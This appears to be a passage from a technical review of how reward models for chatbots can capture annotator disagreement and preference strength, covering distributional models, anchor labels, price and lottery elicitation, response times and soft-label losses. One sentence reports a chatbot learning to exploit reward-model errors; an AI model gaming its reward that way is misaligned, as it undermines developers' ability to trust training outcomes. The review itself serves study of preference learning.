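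The same rule would be harmful in the college admissions example. With the utilities assumed earlier, information about the Pell Grant has a mean utility of 1.2 and a spread of 4.4. The 1st percentile of the matching normal curve is −9, although no student loses more than 1 unit. Because a normal curve is symmetric, fitting one to a response that a few people love implies that a few others hate it.

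### Learning from ties and strength labels

The 2023 loss uses only the winner of each comparison. *Diverging Preferences* replaced it with a loss that fits every label MultiPref annotators can give, including ties and preference strength. The difference between the draws for A and B again follows a normal curve, and fixed cut-offs divide the curve into five ranges, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs, with negative signs, apply to preferences for B.

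The table shows the predicted labels for two pairs in which A and B have equal means. The combined spread is the standard deviation of the difference.

| Label | Combined spread 0.5 | Combined spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

A tie and a split would both produce an even vote, but their labels differ. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted percentages are from the annotators' labels.

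The 2025 method also drops the assumption that a person's judgements of A and B are independent. Someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the combined spread is therefore

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where the correlation ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. To find divided pairs afterwards, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means that the spreads are large compared with the difference in means.

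HelpSteer2 also trains a classifier to predict the percentage of annotators who will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s measures how divisive the response is. A response with 30 per cent 1s and 30 per cent 5s scores 0.09, while one with 2 per cent 1s and 30 per cent 5s scores 0.006.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
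|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-point classifier | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is the rate at which the higher-scoring response matches an annotator's choice. Fitting all the labels improved detection of divided pairs without reducing accuracy, whereas the 2023 loss did badly on accuracy. The classifier's lead on HelpSteer2 is less certain, because that test set has only 69 strongly divided pairs. The classifier also needs a separate rating of each response, which most preference datasets lack.

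An AUROC of 0.615 is still a weak signal. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance among strongly divided pairs and among the rest, flagging the top fifth of MultiPref test pairs would catch about 31 per cent of the strongly divided ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 15 per cent of all test pairs.

Part of the shortfall comes from the panels, not the reward model. For the pair with a combined spread of 2 in the earlier table, 23 per cent of people significantly prefer each response, but a panel of four will contain significant preferences on both sides only 37 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model of the population would therefore seem to make many mistakes.

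Research on other rating tasks has found similar results. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compared models that directly predict the variance of people's ratings with models that predict the whole distribution. The distribution models often ranked items by disagreement more accurately, perhaps because predicting variance directly overfits noise. But all the models' predictions clustered in the middle, and they understated the variance of the most divisive items. Such predictions are therefore more reliable for ranking items by disagreement than for estimating how much people disagree.

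### The scale problem

Comparisons alone also cannot determine the common scale of the means and spreads, as Fang and colleagues prove. They determine only the ratio of gap to noise, so multiplying every mean and every spread by 3 leaves P unchanged. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves P unchanged, but that is equally true of Bradley-Terry scores.

A single factor for the whole dataset would do little harm, since it changes neither the order of the spreads nor r². But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own factor and every predicted probability would still be correct. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first prompt divides people more. Only the network's tendency to treat similar texts alike keeps the factors similar across prompts.

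The strength labels in the 2025 method reduce this problem because the method's cut-offs stay fixed. Tripling the combined spread from 2 to 6 would lower the predicted share of ties from 20 to 7 per cent, which would not match the recorded ties. The scale is then only as accurate as the labels, and it shifts between prompts if annotators use "significantly better" more freely on some than on others. A single pair also shows only the combined spread, not how much each response contributes.

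Fang and colleagues instead add information about single responses. Their method uses two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which divide responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ be the probability that a judgement of a response lies above the lower threshold and q₂ the probability that it lies above the upper one. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to these probabilities, then

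σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

These two equations determine the mean and the spread. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1, and annotators judge a response bad 16 per cent of the time, normal 68 per cent and good 16 per cent. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the percentages are 31, 38 and 31, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues call the threshold labels anchors. They train on the preference loss, with vote shares as soft labels, plus 0.1 times an anchor loss.

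In simulations with known means and spreads, the model with anchors recovered both, and the model without anchors did not. The simulated anchors came from the same random judgements as the simulated votes, as the theory requires.

### Anchors from other AI models

Real preference datasets rarely include labels for whether a response is good or bad in itself, so Fang and colleagues took the anchors from AI models. They used Skywork, a public reward model, and two DeepSeek language models that graded each response on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses counted as bad and a quarter as good.

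The training data came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose ten "voters" are reward models. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark, for models built from a small version of Llama. The last column shows the accuracy of each anchor source used alone.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Anchor source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
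| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

Anchors helped in every row, and most of the benefit remained with half as many. Fang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot against each reward model and had another reward model grade its responses. Response quality held up with the anchored models. With majority labels, or with a mean and spread but no anchors, it soon declined as the chatbot learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

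These gains do not show that the anchors separated quality from division. In five of the six anchored results, the source of the anchors was more accurate than the model trained on them, so the anchors may have helped simply by supplying a stronger model's estimates of quality. Training a reward model without a spread on the same anchors would have tested this. The gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 per cent there, below plain Bradley-Terry at 59.3.

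The anchors also contain little information about how much people differ. The theory requires the share of human judgements above each threshold, but an AI model gives each response one fixed label. If the reward model can predict that label from the text, the anchor loss keeps falling as the spread shrinks towards zero, even for a response that divides people. The human votes then have to increase the spread, but Fang and colleagues discarded all evenly split pairs, where opinion was most divided.

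They do report that the anchors weakened the correlation between the predicted means and spreads, which they take as a sign that the two now measure different things. A direct test would check whether the spreads are larger where annotators disagree, as *Diverging Preferences* did with AUROC.

### AI judges on divided pairs

AI judges are a doubtful source of information about whether people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* gave pairs of responses to a language model with the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which allow it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of pairs where annotators disagreed, 73 per cent of pairs where they agreed on a winner, and 43 per cent of pairs they judged tied. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57, 65 and 52 per cent, in the same order. Picking a winner can be right even when annotators disagree, as in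 a three-to-one vote, but the judge's verdict does not show that they disagreed.

A distributional reward model can help find the prompts where this matters. The researchers ran their five-point classifier on WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score chatbots, and read the 50 prompts the classifier rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In another six, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five of them. A chatbot that refuses or asks questions as a matter of policy would score lower for a choice on which people are split. *Diverging Preferences* recommends removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

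### Distributions with several peaks

A normal curve has one peak, so it misrepresents two opposed camps. If half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the best-fitting curve centres on 2, a rating that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid choosing the distribution's shape in advance. They use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a score for the response in small steps. Drawing 32 scores for the same response gives a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

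Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators had given 24 per cent of responses both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The model's distribution had several peaks for 63 per cent of these polarised responses and 38 per cent of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point.

The difference is real but modest. Nearly half of the responses to which the model gave several peaks had ratings that differed by at most one point. Using the peaks as a yes-or-no test for polarised responses gives an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the five-point classifier's 0.65 on pairs. The two methods make very different assumptions but have similar accuracy, which suggests that the shape of the curve is not the main obstacle.

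### What the spread measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues intended the spread to capture every kind of hidden context, from differences between people to random noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which predicts how people rate emotions over time, likewise attributes the variance in ratings to ambiguous material, differences in perception and delayed responses.

A split vote or a wide spread of judgements can come from people with different fixed opinions or from people who all waver, and anonymous votes are not enough to tell these causes apart. A reward model can therefore learn that judgements vary without learning whether people disagree, unless the developer asks the same people again.

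The spread can also reflect the reward model's own uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to exclude uncertainty that comes from limited data, but a network trained on limited data has no reliable way to do so. Wang and colleagues used their predicted distributions to discard the 30 per cent of decisions that looked least certain. In a test of selecting correct answers to mathematics problems, this raised the model's accuracy from 51 to 57 per cent. Those answers are either right or wrong whatever an annotator prefers, so the distributions must partly show where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

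Even if a response's spread measured only differences in taste, it would not show how divided people are when choosing between two responses. Two versions of the same joke might each have a spread of 2 because people differ widely about that kind of humour, but anyone who likes one version tends to like the other. If the correlation is 0.95 and the better version's mean is 1 unit higher, 94 per cent of people will prefer it, whereas a model that treats the judgements as independent predicts 64 per cent. The detection formula in *Diverging Preferences* leaves out the correlation that the method uses in training, so it would rate this pair as highly divisive even though nearly everyone agrees on which version is funnier.

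## How can annotators report how much they care?

A vote for one option over another doesn't show how strongly the annotator prefers it, so a developer who wants to know has to collect that information separately. Annotators can express the strength of a preference in words, ratings, money or odds, or the developer can measure how quickly they choose.

These methods produce different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale shows only the order, like first, second and third place in a race. An interval scale also shows the size of the differences, as finishing times do. A developer who trains for the highest average reward needs differences that are meaningful and comparable between prompts, because training that improves one answer often makes another worse.

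| Method | Question | Resulting scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Is A slightly better, better or much better than B? | Rough order of gaps | People use the grades differently |
| Separate ratings | How good is each response, from 1 to 5? | Order of responses | Small differences disappear |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to get A instead of B? | Differences, for one person | Usually nobody really pays |
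| Lottery | What chance of the best response would you take over a certain B? | Differences, for one person | Answers depend on attitudes to risk |
| Response time | Which is better? (with a clock running) | Differences, if the person is always equally careful | Time also depends on reading |

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Grades are the easiest to collect, but their meaning depends on the instructions. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines by Wang and colleagues, "slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference. "Much better" requires a difference of at least two points in helpfulness on a five-point scale, as when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

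Under these rules, an annotator would grade the other response "much better" whether the mistake was a wrong quiz answer or a wrong dose of medicine. The grade reflects how badly a response fails at its task, not how much the failure matters. Annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so many of the highest-stakes pairs are missing. Since personal preference belongs under "slightly better", an annotator who can't stand long answers has no proper way to report how strongly they feel.

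Grades rank preferences by strength, but the developer chooses any numbers attached to them. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose between four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tried converting these to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and also to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both versions make a significant preference three times as strong as a slight one, a ratio that no annotator stated. Most developers avoid this problem by discarding the grades and keeping only which response the annotator preferred, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

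In theory, annotators could report how much they care just by ranking the gaps between options. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of these gaps determines the options' utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. But annotators would have to say whether they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D for a great many such comparisons. Sorting preferences into three or four grades of strength gives only a crude version of this ranking.

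Slight preferences are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their graded comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 cases. The researchers found the "slightly better" answers so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs labelled "much better". Different people also agree only moderately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.489 for direction and strength together before they removed outlying annotations and contested pairs.

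### Rating each response separately

An annotator can instead score each response, and the developer can subtract one score from the other. The scores also show whether both responses are good or both are bad, which a comparison does not. But subtracting assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a short scale hides small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5 and then compared them. When the two had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases.

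Across all pairs, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the graded preference at 0.90. The two methods may measure the same thing, but the correlation may also be high because annotators compared the responses right after rating them and because it uses averages that exclude outliers.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons independently and found much less agreement. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 40.6 per cent of 500 pairs, while unrelated verdicts in the same proportions would have matched on 33 per cent. Most mismatches involved a tie under one method, but when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. In one example, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them marked the denser one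 down for not following the instructions.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since annotators agreed on comparisons only 62.7 per cent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them chose a tie. But the format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the win rate rose above the original chatbot's by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.3 points with the rating-trained one. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the rating-trained one.

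### Why comparisons within a prompt are not enough

Better grades or finer ratings would not solve a more basic problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove their impossibility result with two prompts and two models. Suppose a hospital and a greeting card company are each choosing a model. The first prompt asks for the dose of a medicine, and the second asks for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the right dose and a dull poem, while model 2 gives a wrong dose and a lovely poem.

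| | Hospital | Card company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the right dose over the wrong one | 100 | 1 |
| Value of the lovely poem over the dull one | 1 | 10 |
| Better model | Model 1 | Model 2 |

Both annotators prefer the right dose and the lovely poem, so their comparisons within each prompt are identical, even though they differ in which preference matters more to them. An algorithm that sees only those comparisons will choose the wrong model for one of them.

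The proof holds even if the two developers agree on every preference between responses to the same prompt, including preferences between random mixtures of responses. A developer could therefore know that the gap in value between the lovely poem and a mediocre one is exactly twice the gap between the mediocre one and the dull one, and still not know how poems compare with doses. Comparisons within prompts measure value in a separate unit for each prompt, and choosing a model requires converting between those units.

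Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another can show on which prompt an annotator's preference is stronger. If someone ranks the right dose above the lovely poem, and the dull poem above the wrong dose, they must care more about the difference between the doses than the difference between the poems, because both poems rank between the two doses. Sun and colleagues used simulated annotators to test comparisons between prompts. The resulting reward models selected better responses than models trained on comparisons within prompts, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar.

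The annotators were simulated with a reward model, which scores every response on one scale. People may not have such a scale. For example, an annotator could reasonably call a perfect poem and a perfect dose recommendation equally good, since each perfectly serves its purpose.

### Asking for a price

Annotators can report how much they care in money, which people use every day to compare the value of different things. For each pair of responses, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to pick the better one and enter the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to an annotator, a $5 improvement is worth as much to them as five $1 improvements, even across different prompts.

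The payment w then becomes the target for the reward gap Δ, with the loss

(Δ − w)²

This loss is lowest when the gap equals the payment, whereas the loss for a unanimous vote keeps falling as the gap widens. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on payments finds the developer's favourite among the possible models, given unlimited data and payments that equal the true differences in utility. They also adapted DPO to use this loss and called the result cardinal DPO (CDPO).

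The CardinalPrefs dataset contains the prices that five annotators named for over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, were paid about $15 an hour. They reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing a winner, which adds little expense compared with hiring a panel for every pair.

Only one person priced each training pair, so the training data cannot show whether people agree on prices. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the usual answer instead of giving their own. The dataset also mixes dollar amounts with values relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

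Whitfill and Slocum give one example each of a high and a low price, drawn at random. The high one, 6.34, was for a list of common data structures instead of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The low one, 0.13, was for the more formal of two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family". The prices are in a sensible order, but "#NAME?" looks more like a fault in the data than something a chatbot wrote.

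The annotators never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments to argue that stated and real payments are not very different. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, it would not matter, because the researchers rescaled the numbers. Uneven exaggeration would still distort the results. Someone who would really pay $5 for the right dose and $1 for the better poem might say $20 and $1, because a wrong dose sounds serious. The exchange rate between the two would then be four times too high. Annotators are also pricing answers to other people's questions, so they have to imagine needing them.

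### What training on prices achieved

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the reward gaps matched the prices on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 56 per cent lower for CDPO than for DPO, which was trained only on the winners. They conclude that prices contain information about intensity that winners lack. This is probably true, but the test favours CDPO, because CDPO is trained to minimise this same error. If a model's gaps were proportional to the prices but twice as large, its squared error would be the same as that of a model that always predicted zero, even though the ratios between its gaps would all be correct. A correlation between gaps and prices would have been a fairer test.

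They also object to the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that prices do not follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry assumes only that the noise in each comparison is logistic, not that the gaps vary in any particular way from one pair to the next.

In a more direct experiment, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. They also compared and priced the responses to each prompt. Training on comparisons favours the model that wins more prompts, while training on prices favours the one with the larger total value. In 90 per cent of the 401 trials, CDPO put more weight on the model that annotators preferred, compared with 83 per cent for DPO.

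The methods chose different models in only 48 trials. Going by the published percentages, annotators agreed with CDPO in 32 of these, agreed with DPO in 4 and were indifferent in 12. This is the best evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. However, annotators who had priced the three improvements may have just added up their own prices when they judged the models. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect.

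One simulation used exact score differences from a reward model in place of human prices. CDPO reached 50 per cent higher average utility than DPO and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Real prices contain errors, so the simulation shows how useful prices would be if annotators could state them perfectly.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a chatbot on the real prices. The first five rows of the table show how often each method scored the preferred response higher on held-out pairs.

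| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did about as well as DPO overall, better on the important pairs and worse on style. We would expect this pattern from a method that gives up small improvements for large ones. But both methods were barely better than chance overall, and both were worse than chance on improvements in substance. The figures for style are exactly two thirds and five ninths, so that group may have contained very few pairs.

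The size of CDPO's advantage also depended heavily on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses a β of 0.1. With 0.01, CDPO scored 65 per cent on all pairs and DPO scored 50. With 0.25, both scored 34 per cent, so they ranked the wrong response higher about twice as often as the right one. CDPO never scored below DPO on the three measures that the researchers repeated, but its lead ranged from 0 to 28 points.

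On Arena-Hard, which compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 55 per cent more often than DPO. The difference was about ten of the benchmark's 500 prompts, so chance could explain it. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

### Trade-offs between prompts or between people?

Whitfill and Slocum write that they aim to satisfy a single preference, the developer's, and so do not face the problem of combining different people's preferences. They still used five annotators, and put their prices on a common scale by dividing each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation.

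Suppose one annotator would pay $10 for the right dose and $1 for the better poem, while another would pay $1 and 10 cents. After the division, their numbers are identical. The division preserves the ten-to-one ratio between the dose and the poem but removes the tenfold difference between the two people, whatever its cause.

Prices could help with trade-offs between people if a dollar meant the same to everyone. A model trained with squared loss learns the average price, with payments for B counted as negative, so a few people who would pay a lot for B could outweigh a majority who would pay a little for A. But keeping prices in dollars gives richer annotators more influence, and dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation hides when someone cares strongly about everything.

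Even for a single developer, the method works only if the annotators share the developer's priorities. A hospital wants to know how much a wrong dose would harm its patients, but a student annotator's willingness to pay for a better answer measures that only indirectly.

### Choosing between gambles

Lotteries can measure how much annotators care without using money. An annotator could choose between improving the poem for certain and having some chance of correcting the dose, with the other answer left as it was. Someone who is indifferent when the chance is 1 per cent values correcting the dose 100 times as much as improving the poem. The lottery has to involve both prompts, because gambles between responses to a single prompt can't measure how much the annotator cares about one prompt relative to the other.

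Lotteries suit language models well because a chatbot gives each possible response with some probability, so choosing between two chatbots already means choosing between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum use this to prove that if a developer's preferences between models meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory, the developer ranks models by average reward under some assignment of rewards to responses. They suggest lottery questions for future research but did not test them.

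The answers would depend on attitudes to risk, as with any utilities derived from gambles. A cautious annotator who demanded a 5 per cent chance would seem to value the dose only 20 times as much as the poem. Small probabilities are also hard to judge, and an annotator who says 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent halves the estimate.

### What a quick answer reveals

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards one option, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper limit of a, and B when it reaches −a. A large difference in utility makes the total drift faster, so it reaches the preferred option's limit sooner and the noise has less time to push it to the other one.

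Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas. If u is the utility gap in favour of A,

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) · tanh(au)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The choice probability has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows both quantities for a = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

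| Utility gap u | Chooses A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 hardly changes the choices but halves the response time. Response times could therefore separate strong preferences from very strong ones, which repeated votes cannot do in practice once people always give the same answer. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A customer who skips a product at once probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times helped an algorithm find a person's best option with fewer errors. They helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak.

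The estimate is a person's average choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1, divided by their average decision time. It equals u/a, the utility gap divided by the person's caution. For one person whose caution never changes, this is an interval scale that also works across prompts.

But people may well take more care when more is at stake. Suppose an annotator has a utility gap (u) of 3 and a caution level (a) of 3 on a medical question, and both are 1 on a greeting. The ratio u/a is 1 in both cases, so the stronger preference appears no stronger. Repeated answers could separate u from a, since choices depend on their product rather than their ratio. Even then, the gap would be in units of the person's own decision noise, which may differ between people.

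Theoretical work on chatbot training usually assumes this problem does not exist. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that response times let a model adapt to new people's preferences when choices alone do not, but it assumes that everyone stops deliberating at the same threshold. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the use of response times to neural-network reward models, with a loss designed to keep small errors in modelling the times from biasing the rewards.

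Reading time is a bigger obstacle in practice. Li and colleagues subtract a fixed amount of time for taking in the options, which is plausible when people can grasp them at a glance. But an annotator may spend a minute reading two long chatbot responses and only a second choosing between them. Reading habits also vary. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read responses, describes re-reading and suggests encouraging annotators to finish both responses. Someone who stops halfway through will be quick even without a strong preference.

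These problems may explain why response times were no more useful than a random order on MultiPref. An interface could start timing only after the annotator has read both responses, but many annotators will already have decided by then.

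## How do training losses use vote shares and strength labels?

Developers can use a vote share or strength label in the training loss as the probability that the reward model should predict, a margin that the reward gap should exceed, a target for the gap itself, a weight on the example, or a noise scale that divides the gap. The same annotations can lead to different reward gaps depending on which use they choose.

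Suppose three annotators find response A slightly better than B, and a fourth finds B much better. On a scale from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), their strength labels are 1, 1, 1 and 3. A's vote share is 0.75. If labels in favour of B count as negative, the average label is (1 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0. A leads on votes but ties on strength, so the example shows which information each loss uses. As before, Δ is A's score minus B's, and the best-fitting gap is the value of Δ with the lowest total loss over the four annotations.

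### Grades as target probabilities

When the vote share is the soft label, the cross-entropy loss fits the score gap between the two responses to the log-odds of the share, which is 1.10 for a 75% share. This loss does not use the strength labels.

Liu and colleagues use grades in the same loss by assigning each one a number from 0 to 1. On their five-point scale, "better" is 1, "slightly better" is 0.75, "same" is 0.5, and the two grades favouring the other response are 0.25 and 0. In the example, three labels of 0.75 and one of 0 average 0.56, which gives a gap of 0.25.

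They justify this by assuming that, on every pair, the graded answers average to the share of the population that prefers A. They call this assumption "wisdom of the crowd". The name comes from Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The assumption that the average grade equals the vote share holds only for some populations. It holds if every annotator labels A "slightly better", which is graded 0.75, and would pick A 75 per cent of the time in a forced choice. It fails if they all give that label but would always pick A, because the average grade is still 0.75 while the vote share is 1. It also fails if one side feels more strongly than the other, as in the example, where the grades average 0.56 and the vote share is 0.75.

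Liu and colleagues suggest making strength labels correspond to vote shares by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population prefers the response. Annotators would then have to forecast other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and they can't see how many people share their taste. Suppose 75 per cent prefer A, and everybody believes that three quarters of people agree with them. The majority would estimate A's share at 0.75 and the minority at 0.25, for an average of 0.625 and a log-odds gap of 0.51 instead of 1.10. The labels would also no longer show how strongly annotators hold their own preferences.

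Liu and colleagues prove that for any population share, some pattern of graded answers averages to that share. For example, with a share of 0.8 and the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, 60 per cent of people could answer 1 and the rest 0.5. The proof shows that the assumption is coherent, but not that annotators answer this way. In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models than binary ones. One of the four label systems compared used the exact preference probability, which nobody can observe in human annotations.

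### Strong preferences as near-unanimity

Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), a 2024 method, also turns strength labels into target probabilities, but much more extreme ones. In the version Khorasani and colleagues tested, a label k becomes the target σ(2.2k).

| Label | Target probability | People who would choose the other response | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 2.2 |
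| Better | 0.988 | 1 in 82 | 4.4 |
| Much better | 0.999 | 1 in 736 | 6.6 |

Using one annotator's "much better" as a vote-share target implies that hardly anyone in a crowd of 700 would disagree. Real annotators, such as those in MultiPref, disagree far more than that.

The targets are easier to understand as reward gaps, since the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2k. Khorasani and colleagues didn't derive the factor of 2.2 from anything about the annotators. They tried 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2, and kept the value whose chatbot scored highest on a separate reward model. A factor of 0.3 would have turned the same three labels into targets of 0.57, 0.65 and 0.71, all below the 0.75 that Liu and colleagues' scale gives "slightly better".

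The loss also does little to separate "better" from "much better", because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. At a gap of 4.4, the loss's slope is zero for "better" and −0.011 for "much better", which is almost the same as the −0.012 for a hard label. In the example, the four targets average 0.68, and the gap that fits them best is 0.73.

On HelpSteer3, chatbots trained with MMPO won 44 to 49 per cent of comparisons against chatbots trained with ordinary DPO. Khorasani and colleagues trained each chatbot only once and did not tune the competing methods exhaustively, so these figures are weak evidence against MMPO.

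### Geometric averaging in DPO

DPO can use a vote share as a soft label, just as a reward model can. This version is called conservative DPO. When the vote is tied, its loss pulls the scores of the two responses together. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, consider this an unnecessary change to the model and would prefer that tied pairs have no effect on training.

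Their method replaces the winning response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), where p is the share for A. It swaps the two exponents for the losing response. The logarithms then combine into a single factor:

L(Δ) = −log σ((2p − 1) · Δ)

The factor 2p − 1 is A's lead in the vote. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.5 for three votes to one and 0 for a tie.

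Suppose the model has a gap of 3 on a pair with a vote share of 0.75. With the share as a target, the loss has a slope of +0.20, so training narrows the gap towards 1.10. With geometric averaging, the slope is −0.09, so training widens the gap further. Here the vote share affects how fast the gap grows, but the loss has no finite optimum.

Geometric averaging multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, which is the same as dividing it by a noise scale of 1/(2p − 1). That scale is 1 for a unanimous vote, 2 for a three-to-one vote and infinite for a tie. The method therefore treats disagreement among annotators as noise. This is reasonable if the minority made mistakes, but if their tastes really differ, the method discards that difference.

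Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, can use the vote share p in another way. It fits the gap with a squared-error loss, and its soft-label version sets the target gap proportional to 2p − 1. A unanimous vote then has a finite target, and a three-to-one vote has half that target.

Furuta and colleagues tested the losses on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat those of a larger PaLM 2 model. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday tasks to plan, such as going to see a film.

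| Use of the soft label | Anthropic helpfulness | Plasma Plan | Plasma Plan without labels of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO with hard labels) | 86.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Target probability | 83.3% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Geometric averaging | 88.9% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Using the soft label as a target gave the worst results, especially when the labels were far from 1, but the models trained this way were the best on average at predicting which response the judge would prefer. Furuta and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. Their chatbots always gave their most probable answer, and the win rate didn't penalise too large a gap between answers, so exaggerating the gap in favour of the better answer could only help.

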